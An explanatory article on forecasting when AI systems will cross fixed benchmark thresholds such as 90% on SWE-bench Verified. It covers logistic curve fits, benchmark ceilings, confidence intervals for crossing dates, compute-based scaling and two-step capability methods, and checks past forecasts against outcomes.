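# Forecasting When AI Systems Will Cross Fixed Evaluation Thresholds

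## What is a threshold forecast, and what does it need?

A threshold forecast is a prediction of when an AI system will first reach a fixed score on a benchmark. A benchmark is a test that researchers use to compare AI systems, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. The threshold is the score chosen in advance, and the crossing date is the first date any eligible system reaches it. Some forecasters compute crossing dates by extending a curve through past scores. Others pool the judgment of many people, using surveys or markets where people bet on the outcome.

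A typical question is when an AI system will score 90% on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, each based on a real report of a bug or missing feature. The AI system receives the report and the project's code as it stood before the change, and edits the code. The edit must pass two sets of tests that the system never sees, one for the change itself and one to check that nothing else has broken. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 programmers screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, and threw out about two thirds of them, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests. The 500 tasks come from the remainder.

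A forecast of when AI systems will score 90% predicts only a test result, and a working programmer would ask for more than passing the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that the people who maintain such projects would have refused about half of the passing solutions, though the AI systems had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human would.

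Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, has had the question *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) open since September 2024. The question's 15 forecasters put the crossing date at January 7, 2026. The earliest published score above 90% appears to be 93.9%, which the AI company Anthropic reported for its model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Whether that score settles the question depends on its resolution, meaning the rules for deciding the answer, and the one-line version of the question includes almost none of those rules.

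### What has to be fixed

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a benchmark score as

*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*

Here *θ* is the model's ability at a given date, *p* is the way the tester prompts and equips it, *r* is the computing budget, *j* is the scoring procedure and *ε* is random error. The function *h* is specific to one version of one benchmark. Costa concedes that the formula is only a way to keep track of these factors, but it shows that a score can change while *θ* stays the same, which makes forecasting difficult.

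A threshold forecast first needs a specific version of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its benchmark page *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic ran 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI runs 484, because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. These omissions probably matter little. Leaving out the 16 changes GPT-5 Mini's score by a tenth of a point and could change any score by at most 3.2 points. The software around the tasks matters more. In February 2026 Epoch AI rebuilt its tools, test environments and limits on text length, and scores rose significantly on the same tasks.

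Those tools are part of elicitation, the effort that a tester puts into prompts, tools and computing time to draw the best performance from a model. To edit a project, a model needs a scaffold, a program that passes it the task, runs its commands and returns the results. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on an easier selection of SWE-bench tasks, depending on the scaffold. The spread for recent models is smaller but still large enough to change the date when a threshold is crossed. *SWE-bench Verified*, a results table from the independent testing company Vals AI, lists GPT 5.5 at 82.6% in a minimal scaffold and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The official SWE-bench leaderboard therefore keeps a separate list for models that all run in the same minimal setup, while its main list accepts any system, so a threshold question has to specify which list it uses.

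The Manifold market *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, where people bet play money, has unusually detailed rules about what counts. Any scaffold is acceptable, provided the computing power costs no more than a human's wages for the same job, and the system gets one attempt per task. OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for its model o3 in December 2024, but *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) rejected the figure under the one-attempt rule because it was the best of five attempts. Picking the best of five requires hidden tests, which a programmer at work does not have. Epoch AI's later review of the same forecasts listed 71.7% as the level after o3's announcement, so even people working from one survey could start from different baselines.

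The crossing date also depends on whose reported score counts. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's 93.9% itself, as an average over five runs. Vals AI's table does not include Mythos Preview, and the three rival or earlier models in Anthropic's comparison (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) all score between 78% and 79% there. If only Vals AI's figures counted, the crossing date would probably fall later in 2026. By September 1, the top score in that table was 97.0%.

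Finally, a threshold forecast needs a rule for awkward cases. Under the Manifold market's rules, the website AI Digest supplies the deciding number, a score exactly on a boundary goes to the higher band, and the resolver may adjust or discard a score if training on the answers has substantially raised it. The last case is a real concern, since OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original human repair, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Anthropic also found signs of memorization in Mythos Preview, but the model's pass rate stayed roughly level as Anthropic removed the suspect tasks. That favors counting the score, although Anthropic built the memorization detector itself.

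### "What score by this date?" and "what date for this score?"

The frontier is the best score that any system has reached up to a given date. To forecast when it will cross a threshold, forecasters ask either how high the frontier will be on a given date or when it will reach the threshold score, and readers easily confuse the two questions. On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, possible paths for the frontier fan out from today's score. A vertical cut through these paths at December 31, 2025 gives a distribution of scores, while a horizontal cut at 90% gives a distribution of dates.

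The two cuts agree at one point. A record cannot fall, so any path that lies at or above 90% on December 31 must have crossed the 90% line on or before that day. If *S*(*t*) is the frontier on date *t* and *T* is the crossing date, then

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = P(*S*(*t*) ≥ 90%)

A forecaster can turn score forecasts into a date forecast by plotting the chance that the score will be at least 90% at each of several dates. If the chances are 20% for the end of December, 50% for the end of March and 80% for the end of September, the median crossing date is the end of March, and there is a 20% chance that the score will still be below 90% at the end of September.

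A single vertical cut gives only one point on that curve, though it can be an informative one. In February 2025, ten forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) gave a median of 94.2% for the end of that year, with the middle half of their distribution between 90.5% and 96.9%. This implies at least a 75% chance of crossing 90% by the end of 2025. Later in the year, bettors on Manifold gave the 90% to 100% band a 5% chance.

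Converting a score forecast into a date forecast divides any error in the score by the speed of progress, so the same error shifts the date further when progress is slow. Binksmith and colleagues counted a rise in the frontier from 55% to 62% in December 2024, and at that speed a forecast seven points too high gives a date one month too early. OpenAI reported a rise of only six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, over the six months to February 2026, which would make the same forecast seven months too early. The possibility of slow progress therefore widens the late side of a date forecast. Nine forecasters on Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) gave a median of July 2025, with a lower quartile five months earlier and an upper quartile fourteen months later.

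Scores on some benchmarks may never cross the threshold, because faulty tasks can hold a benchmark's ceiling, the highest attainable score, below 100%. Epoch AI has estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified contain errors. If no system could pass those tasks, the ceiling would be between 90% and 95%, near the threshold. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 often failed, and reviewers found serious defects in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark. If all of those had been impossible, no system could have scored above 84%. Models have scored 97%, so either most of the defective tasks were passable or the models remembered the answers.

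A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The top five models in Vals AI's table are within 1.6 points of each other, or eight tasks out of 500.

Two standard ways to check a forecaster are to run a backtest and to measure calibration. A backtest fits a forecasting method to earlier data, say all scores up to the end of 2024, and compares its output with what happened afterwards. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about three quarters of the events they give a 75% chance will happen. Judging this takes many resolved questions. The Metaculus forecasters who leaned heavily towards 90% were wrong, because the best eligible score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, but a well-calibrated forecaster is also wrong on about a quarter of the events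 they give a 75% chance. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the shortage of resolved questions among the field's main weaknesses.

### The tests, and what a threshold refers to

Seven benchmarks recur in the record of such forecasts:

- MMLU has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional examinations.
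- MATH has 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, each with a single final answer.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 repairs to real Python projects, with hidden tests as the judge.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, which took the fastest human teams between two minutes and 25 hours.
- RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, on a scale where 0 is the starting code and 1 is an expert's reference solution.
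- OSWorld has 369 everyday computer tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts.
- FrontierMath has hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days.

The 90% in the opening question is a round number that doesn't mark any particular change in a system's abilities. A human baseline is more meaningful, but it depends on which humans are tested. On OSWorld, the usual baseline is 72.4%, the average score of computer science students who had not seen the tasks before. On RE-Bench, with eight hours per task, the median expert scores 0.66 and one at the 90th percentile scores 1.22, so "human level" could refer to either. Small corrections can also change whether a score crosses a threshold. Epoch AI first reported the best OSWorld score of 2025 as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, moving it from below the students' average to just above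 it.

Other thresholds are set on a composite index or in a company's safety policy. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses an index that gives each model a single capability score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold in a safety policy takes judgment. Anthropic decided that its model Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this decision was much less clear than for earlier models.

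### Who makes these forecasts, and why

Evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI run the tests and extrapolate the trends, and METR also measures time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete. Metaculus and Manifold collect predictions from anyone. AI Digest runs a yearly survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 2025 edition drew 421 respondents, who were not representative of the public. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. AI companies also make forecasts. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking and forecasting dangerous abilities in its own models.

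People want threshold dates for different reasons. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* records expectations in advance so that they can be compared with events. Government planners need to know when to act, and Sarma and colleagues advise them to revise their plans when observable triggers occur, such as the first AI systems completing software projects of several weeks unaided. Benchmark builders need to know when they will need a harder test, which is roughly when systems reach 90%. According to the RAND report, leading benchmarks often remain useful for less than two years. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and Vals AI last updated its own results for the benchmark in September 2026 and no longer runs new models on it.

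## How do you turn one benchmark's scores into a crossing date?

Forecasters usually fit a curve to a benchmark's record scores and solve for the date when the curve reaches the threshold. Choosing the curve is harder than doing the calculation, because curves that fit the past scores equally well can reach a high threshold years apart, or never reach it.

### From scores to a date

The first step is to list the frontier scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) keeps a model only if no earlier model scored higher, which usually leaves a few points.

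Scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line through them sooner or later runs off the scale. Forecasters therefore convert each score with the logit,

logit(*s*) = ln( *s* / (1 − *s*) )

where *s* is the score as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity inside the logarithm is the odds of success. A system that passes 60% of the tasks has odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and a logit of 0.41. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60, so the scale has no top, and the last few points before 100% take up a lot of it.

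The forecaster then fits a straight line to the logits, with *t* for the date, *a* for the line's height at *t* = 0 and *b* for its slope:

logit(*S*(*t*)) = *a* + *bt*

Converted back into scores, this line is a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The last step is to put the threshold *q* in place of the score and solve for the crossing date:

*T* = (logit(*q*) − *a*) / *b*

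The real frontier moves in jumps, whenever a company releases a better model, so the actual crossing comes with some release near *T*.

A good reason to expect an S-shape is that a benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulty, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out. The score hardly moves while systems are too weak for almost all of the tasks, climbs fast as their ability passes through the range where most of the tasks lie, and flattens when only the hardest are left. A steady rise in ability would therefore produce an S-shaped score, though ability may not rise steadily.

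The logit is infinite at 0% and 100%, so modelers first move such scores slightly inward, as *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) explains. The logit also magnifies small differences near the ends. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to it, while going from 97% to 98% adds 0.42, ten times as much. A few tasks solved by luck near the top of the scale can therefore tilt the whole line. Fitting the logistic curve directly to the raw scores by least squares avoids this, but it gives almost no weight to differences between very low scores.

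The logit isn't guaranteed to be the right scale, but there is mild evidence for it. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the logit scale and the closely related probit scale, but not on the raw or logarithmic scales, moving to the harder test looked like subtracting a constant from every system's score. This suggests that difficulty and ability trade off simply on the logit scale, though six systems is a small sample.

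### How the ceiling changes the date

Suppose the frontier on some benchmark stands at 20% and rises to 60% a year later, and the threshold is 90%. A straight line through the raw scores rises 40 points a year, so it climbs the 70 points from the first score to the threshold in 1.75 years. On the logit scale, the frontier goes from −1.39 to 0.41, a slope of 1.79 a year. The threshold is at 2.20, so *T* = (2.20 + 1.39) / 1.79 = 2.0 years.

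So far the choice of curve has moved the date by only three months. But this logistic curve levels off at 100%, and faulty tasks can hold the ceiling lower. For a ceiling *c*, the forecaster replaces the 1 in the logit with *c*:

ln( *S* / (*c* − *S*) ) = *a* + *bt*

*T* = ( ln( *q* / (*c* − *q*) ) − *a* ) / *b*

With a ceiling of 95%, the two scores become −1.32 and 0.54 and the threshold becomes 2.89, which gives about 2.3 years. As the ceiling falls towards the threshold, *c* − *q* approaches zero, so its logarithm diverges and the predicted crossing date moves later without limit.

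| Curve through 20% and 60% | Years from the first score to 90% | Speed at 90%, in points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.75 | 40 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 2.0 | 16 |
| Logistic, ceiling 95% | 2.3 | 9 |
| Logistic, ceiling 91% | 3.0 | 2 |
| Logistic, ceiling 90% or lower | never | – |

Every curve that reaches 90% passes exactly through both scores, and an extra score between them would hardly help to choose among the logistic curves. Halfway through the first year, the curve with a 100% ceiling is at 38.0% and the one with a 91% ceiling is at 38.7%, a difference of about three tasks on a 500-task test. The ceiling only becomes visible in the scores once the frontier gets close to it, and by then the forecast is not much use.

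Epoch AI's error estimate suggested a ceiling of 90% to 95% for SWE-bench Verified. With a ceiling in that range, the crossing in the example could happen at any time from 2.3 years onward, or never.

Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100% for all their benchmarks except RE-Bench, where scores can exceed that of the expert's reference solution. For RE-Bench, they used 1.67, the average of the highest scores that the benchmark's builders thought achievable on each task.

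Some benchmarks also need a floor. Guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test gives a score of about 25%, so a score of 30% shows almost no ability. With a floor *f*, the transformed score is ln( (*S* − *f*) / (*c* − *S*) ), and the rest of the method stays the same.

### Do past scores favor one curve?

The logistic curve is symmetrical, so it climbs fastest at half its ceiling and slows down near the top just as it sped up near the bottom. The Gompertz curve, another S-shape, climbs fastest at about 37% of its ceiling and then levels off more gradually. Its formula is *S* = *c* · exp(−exp(−(*a* + *bt*))). If scores rise from 20% to 60% in one year and the ceiling is 100%, the Gompertz curve reaches 90% about 2.4 years after the 20% score, nearly five months later than the logistic curve.

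Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted both curves and a straight line to frontier scores. The dataset covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but Krakauer fitted growth curves to only five benchmarks, each with seven to ten frontier points. These were MMLU, MATH, GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), HumanEval (short Python functions) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Krakauer chose the best fit by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower is better, and by a common rule of thumb a difference of less than 2 means little.

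| Benchmark | Points | Logistic AIC | Gompertz AIC | Straight line AIC | Ceiling of the winning S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | **25.9** | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | **43.5** | – |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | **36.0** | – |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | **34.7** | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | **16.7** | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

The logistic and Gompertz curves never differ by more than 1.3 in AIC, so these scores cannot separate them on any of the five benchmarks. The only clear results are that the straight line beats both S-curves on MATH and that both S-curves beat it on GPQA Diamond. Even these comparisons may favor the S-curves too much, because each has four parameters. With so few points, statisticians often use a corrected AIC that penalizes parameters more heavily, and under it the straight line would also win on MMLU and HumanEval.

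A straight line fits the MATH records well because they come mostly from the steep middle of the curve, which looks straight. That is no reason to extend the line to 90% and beyond, since it would eventually pass 100%. The fitted ceilings also deserve little confidence. The one for HumanEval is 104%, which no system can score, and a ceiling of 92% or 94% with no stated margin of error is little help when the threshold is 90%. A forecaster does better to draw several curves with different plausible ceilings and treat the spread of their crossing dates as part of the forecast.

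### Why the late side is longer

Even with the right curve and ceiling, the slope remains uncertain. Extending the six-point rise that OpenAI reported on SWE-bench Verified along a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% gives a score of 90% in March 2027, about eleven months after Anthropic reported a score above 90%. Two scores half a year apart provide very little evidence about the long-run slope, and underestimating the slope shifts the crossing date more than overestimating it by the same amount.

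In the example, the frontier has reached 60% and is 1.79 logits below the threshold. It is rising by 1.79 logits a year, so the crossing is 12 months away. If the slope has a standard error of 0.4, its 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.6. The crossing comes after 8 months at the fast end and after 21 at the slow end, so the forecast could be 4 months too late or 9 months too early. These errors differ in size, even though the slope's interval is symmetrical, because the slope is in the denominator of *T*. Lowering the slope delays the crossing by more than raising it by the same amount brings it forward.

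The interval widens quickly as the standard error grows. Doubling the standard error to 0.8 stretches the interval from about 6 months to 8 years. Tripling it to 1.2 makes a slope of zero plausible, so the interval has no upper bound.

A shortcut known as the delta method hides all this. It approximates the ratio by a straight line near the best estimate, which always gives an interval of equal length on both sides. Fieller's method, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, avoids the approximation. For a given date *t*, the forecaster asks whether the fitted line's height at *t* differs significantly from the transformed threshold. The interval consists of all the dates for which it does not:

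(*â* + *b̂t* − *k*)² ≤ *z*² (*V*ₐ + 2*tV*ₐᵦ + *t*²*V*ᵦ)

Here *k* is the threshold on the transformed scale, hats mark estimates, *V*ₐ and *V*ᵦ are the variances of the intercept and the slope, *V*ₐᵦ is their covariance, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. As *Methods for confidence interval estimation of a ratio parameter* explains, the method turns a ratio into a sum, because sums of normally distributed quantities are normal and ratios are not.

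On a chart, the forecaster draws an uncertainty band around the fitted line and marks where the threshold falls inside it. The band's upper edge reaches the threshold before the fitted line does, and the lower edge reaches it later, or never if the band widens fast enough.

In the example, suppose the frontier's current level is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.2 logits, and that the two errors are independent. Fieller's interval then runs from about 8 to 22 months, while the delta method's runs from 6 to 18. The delta method's interval both starts and ends too early, and the early end is the worse error for a planner.

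Fieller's interval has two finite ends only if the slope differs significantly from zero. *Ratios* (2007) reports a theorem that any method that always returns a bounded interval can fall short of its stated confidence level by any amount, unless the true denominator (here, the slope) is known to be at least some fixed distance from zero. When the slope is that uncertain, an interval of "after next May, possibly never" accurately reflects what the data can support and is not a failure of the method.

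Many forecasters use the bootstrap instead. They draw new datasets at random from the original points, refit the curve to each and form an interval from the resulting dates. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) found in simulations that bootstrap intervals reached their stated confidence level at smaller sample sizes than delta-method intervals did.

Pimpale and colleagues drew 10,000 bootstrap samples, with an extra step through a general rating of each model, and got lopsided intervals on all three of their benchmarks. For 90% on SWE-bench Verified, using the best publicly known scaffolds, they forecast March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, which is 5 months earlier to 18 months later. For 90% on Cybench, they forecast December 2026, with an interval from 8 months earlier to 28 months later. They also forecast December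 2026 for matching the expert's reference solution on RE-Bench, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They treated the assumed ceiling as exact in all of these intervals, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Does the curve beat a simpler guess?

A fitted curve should at least predict better than a guess that needs no curve. The simplest such guess, called persistence, is that the next value will equal the last one.

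Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested persistence on a related problem. Using 12 sets of dated tasks, such as answering questions about news articles or classifying patents, they predicted how well each of 19 versions of openly available models would do on the next year's or next month's tasks. The models stayed the same while the tasks got newer, so the results are only indirect evidence about the frontier.

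Averaging all earlier scores, as most benchmarks in effect do, missed the next year's score by 3.1 points on average. Persistence, which assumes no change from the latest score, missed by 2.0 points. Extending a straight-line trend did worse than persistence, missing by 2.8 points. Chronos-2, a neural network trained to forecast many kinds of time series, did best, but at 1.9 points it barely improved on persistence.

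Trends and smoothing did help month by month, where persistence missed by 1.7 points, the straight line by 1.5 and Chronos-2 by 1.3. The advantage disappeared again on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that Thomas and colleagues tested separately. Persistence and the straight line both missed by 8.5 points, Chronos-2 by 8.8 and the overall average by 15.5. In every test, using recent scores mattered much more than choosing a clever method.

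Persistence cannot produce a crossing date, because it assumes the frontier score stays the same. It can still serve as a baseline for score forecasts, but it is easy to beat because a record can only go up. For dates, a tougher baseline would be to assume that the frontier keeps gaining points at its latest pace.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested the direct logistic fit by fitting it to the earlier models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks and predicting the later frontier scores. The root-mean-square error was 12.5 points, which equals about nine months of progress at the rate the example's curve is rising when it reaches 90%. Many of the test periods were short, some only two months, so the backtest gives little idea of the error a year or two ahead. Forecasting the scores through a general measure of ability reduced the error to between 8 and 10 points.

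### Training compute instead of the date

Models improve partly because developers use more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model. A forecaster can therefore plot scores against training compute instead of time. The forecaster then fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute and solves for the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the threshold. To get a date, the forecaster also needs to forecast when developers will train a model with that much compute.

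If the threshold requires ten times the compute of today's largest model, the wait depends on how fast compute grows. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months, which would put the threshold two and a half years away. If the doubling slowed to every 18 months, the wait would be five years. The main attraction of the compute axis is that a forecaster who expects a shortage of chips or money can account for it, whereas the slope of a curve fitted to dates already includes past growth in compute.

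Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how well such curves hold up on later models. They used thousands of openly available models and estimated, for each amount of compute, the score that 98% of models do not exceed. Their curve is

*S* = *y*₀ + *L* · *σ*(*a* + *βz*)

where *z* is the base-10 logarithm of compute, *σ* is the standard logistic curve from 0 to 1, *y*₀ is the floor and *y*₀ + *L* is the ceiling. Compute here covers only a model's initial training, and the scores come from models that developers had then trained further to follow instructions or solve problems. Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four consecutive periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next.

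On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many newer models beat the curve on the hardest problems from MATH and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions. Among models with 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, the attainable score on those MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, and on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who had fixed the MATH curve early and relied only on growth in compute would have given a date much too late, because developers found ways to get more out of the same compute.

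The stable results on the other four benchmarks are encouraging, but they don't fully support a threshold forecast, which extrapolates by definition. Zhang and colleagues avoided extrapolating by checking each curve only within the range of compute that both periods shared. Compute was also less informative than one might expect. Predicting a single constant score for each benchmark, without using compute, gave an average calibration error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the logistic curve.

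In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, compute alone predicted about as well as release date alone, with errors of 11.9 and 12.5 points respectively. They used release dates for their actual forecasts because most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use. They speculate that release date captures both growth in compute and better algorithms, which would explain why such a crude variable predicts about as well as compute.

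### When the scores start near zero

All of these methods need scores that have begun to rise. On a new, hard benchmark, even the best models may score just above zero, leaving almost no slope to measure.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions. A system has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score compares the number of moves it needs with the number that people need on their first try. When the benchmark launched on March 25, 2026, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a frontier score of 0.26%.

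A forecaster on that day had no trend to fit. Suppose a model from six months earlier had scored exactly 0%. The logit of zero is negative infinity, so the forecaster would have to replace the zero with some small number. That choice is arbitrary, and the forecast date depends on it. The line reaches 79% after almost four years if the replacement is 0.1%, but after 13 months if it is 0.01%.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score by July was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They put the launch score at 0.51% rather than 0.26%. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, as reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A straight line through the launch and July scores, taken as three and a half months apart, reaches 79% in the spring of 2029. A straight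 line through the logits of those scores reaches it in early December 2026 if the launch score was 0.51%, and in early November if it was 0.26%.

The logit line therefore did very well on that threshold, while the straight line was off by more than two years. The logit line's success was partly luck. The same logit lines put the frontier at roughly 26% to 34% at the start of September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so a forecast for 60% would have been at least a month late. Changing the launch score by a quarter of a percentage point, a difference that would go unnoticed in a high score, also moved the forecast for 79% by about a month.

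Those figures are all for the standard harness, a scaffold that lets the model keep notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves its earlier reasoning between moves. Zeng and colleagues had already used their own harness to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%, though they measured the higher score themselves and used a stronger setting to rerun the games that had gone badly. A 79% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 was thus crossed by September 3 with the reasoning-preserving harness, while the best score on the standard harness was still more than 16 points short.

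## Does it help to combine many tests into one score first?

A curve through one benchmark's record scores uses only a few models, and once the frontier nears the ceiling, further progress barely shows in the scores. Some forecasters therefore use a two-step method. They forecast a general capability score, which doesn't level off at any one benchmark's ceiling, and then convert it into a score on the benchmark in question. In backtests, the best two-step method cut the error by about a third. Real forecasts have gone less well. Of three crossing dates that Pimpale and colleagues published in early 2025 using a two-step method, one was off by a month and the other two were ten months to a year too late.

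### How the two steps work

The first step assumes that the frontier's general capability *C* rises in a straight line:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ + *gt*

Here *C*₀ is the capability at *t* = 0 and *g* is the gain per year. A straight line is possible here because a general capability score has no maximum to run into. The second step converts capability into an expected benchmark score with an S-curve:

*S* = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

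As before, *σ* is the standard logistic curve. *D* is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and *α* sets how steeply the score climbs around that point. Solving the two formulas for the date when the score reaches a threshold *q* gives

*T* = ( *D* + logit(*q*)/*α* − *C*₀ ) / *g*

Substituting the first formula into the second produces a logistic curve in time with slope *αg*, the same kind of curve the direct method fits. The two-step method therefore can't correct a wrong assumption about the curve's shape, but it uses more data to estimate the curve's parameters. The growth rate *g* comes from a measure that stays informative after a single benchmark saturates. The values of *α* and *D* come from every model with a score on the benchmark, including the many that never held a record. Pimpale and colleagues included those models because they expected capability to translate into benchmark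 scores the same way for them as for frontier models.

The split also makes a forecast easier to adjust. A forecaster who expects faster progress can raise *g* and leave the conversion curve alone.

### Two candidates for the general score

Pimpale and colleagues tried two general scores. The first was a principal component, a weighted sum of a model's scores on several benchmarks, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They cite an earlier finding that one such sum accounts for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the sum requires every model to have results on the same benchmarks, and it saturates once all of those benchmarks do.

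The second was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Elo turns these wins and losses into a number. Under the standard formula, a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. Almost every public frontier model has a rating, and ratings can't saturate, because a better model can always beat the current best. But a rating is only meaningful relative to the other models in the pool, which changes constantly, so a forecast made this way is about how a model would perform if it had a certain rating against today's models. The ratings also reflect which answers people like, which is only indirect evidence of skill at repairing software.

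The two measures agree fairly well. A straight line through one accounts for 74% of the variation in the other.

### Six methods and 38 models

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score from either release date or training compute, and can do so directly, through Elo, or through the principal component. Pimpale and colleagues compared the six resulting methods in a backtest on the 38 leaderboard models that also had Elo ratings.

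They sorted the models by release date into four groups of nine or ten. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, then fitted it to the first three and predicted the fourth. With this expanding window, each method learned only from models released before the ones it predicted. The errors below are root-mean-square errors on frontier models, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

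| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the principal component | **0.082** | 0.105 |

Forecasting from the release date through the principal component worked best, but adding an intermediate step doesn't always help. Forecasting from compute through Elo was the worst of the six methods, with an error of almost 20 points. Each test period had few frontier models, and Pimpale and colleagues skipped periods with none, so the small gap between 0.082 and 0.095 is weak evidence of a real difference.

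They also tested the second step on its own, predicting the scores of all models, not just the record holders. They left the target benchmark out of the principal component so that it wouldn't contain part of the answer. Predictions from the principal component missed by 6.8 points, those from Elo by 8.0, those from compute by 10.2 and those from release date by 14.6. Release date did worst even though it was a good starting point for the frontier. This is probably because companies keep releasing small, cheap models alongside their best ones, which makes release date a weak predictor for a model picked at random but a much better one for record holders.

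For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo. This method came second in the backtest, but they chose it because many frontier models lacked the benchmark results needed to compute the principal component.

### A weaker scaffold moves the date by almost two years

Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench in a deliberately simple scaffold to get comparable scores. The scaffold gave each model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and limited it to 50 messages and 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). METR supplied scores for eight models on RE-Bench.

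In this scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold built on the same model solved 62.2%, partly because it used more computing power on each task and had prompts written for this benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast used only scores from their own scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast added the scores on public leaderboards.

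The March 2026 forecast for 90% on SWE-bench Verified assumed high elicitation. With low elicitation, the date was January 2028, 22 months later. Both forecasts used the same general capability trend, so the whole difference came from the conversion curve. On Cybench the gap was only six months, from December 2026 to June 2027, probably because developers had put much less work into Cybench scaffolds. RE-Bench had no public high-elicitation scores, so it got a single forecast.

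### How the dates turned out

| Threshold | Forecast | 95% interval | Reached | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 | 1 month too early |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | February 2026 | 10 months too late |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | by the end of 2025 | about a year too late |

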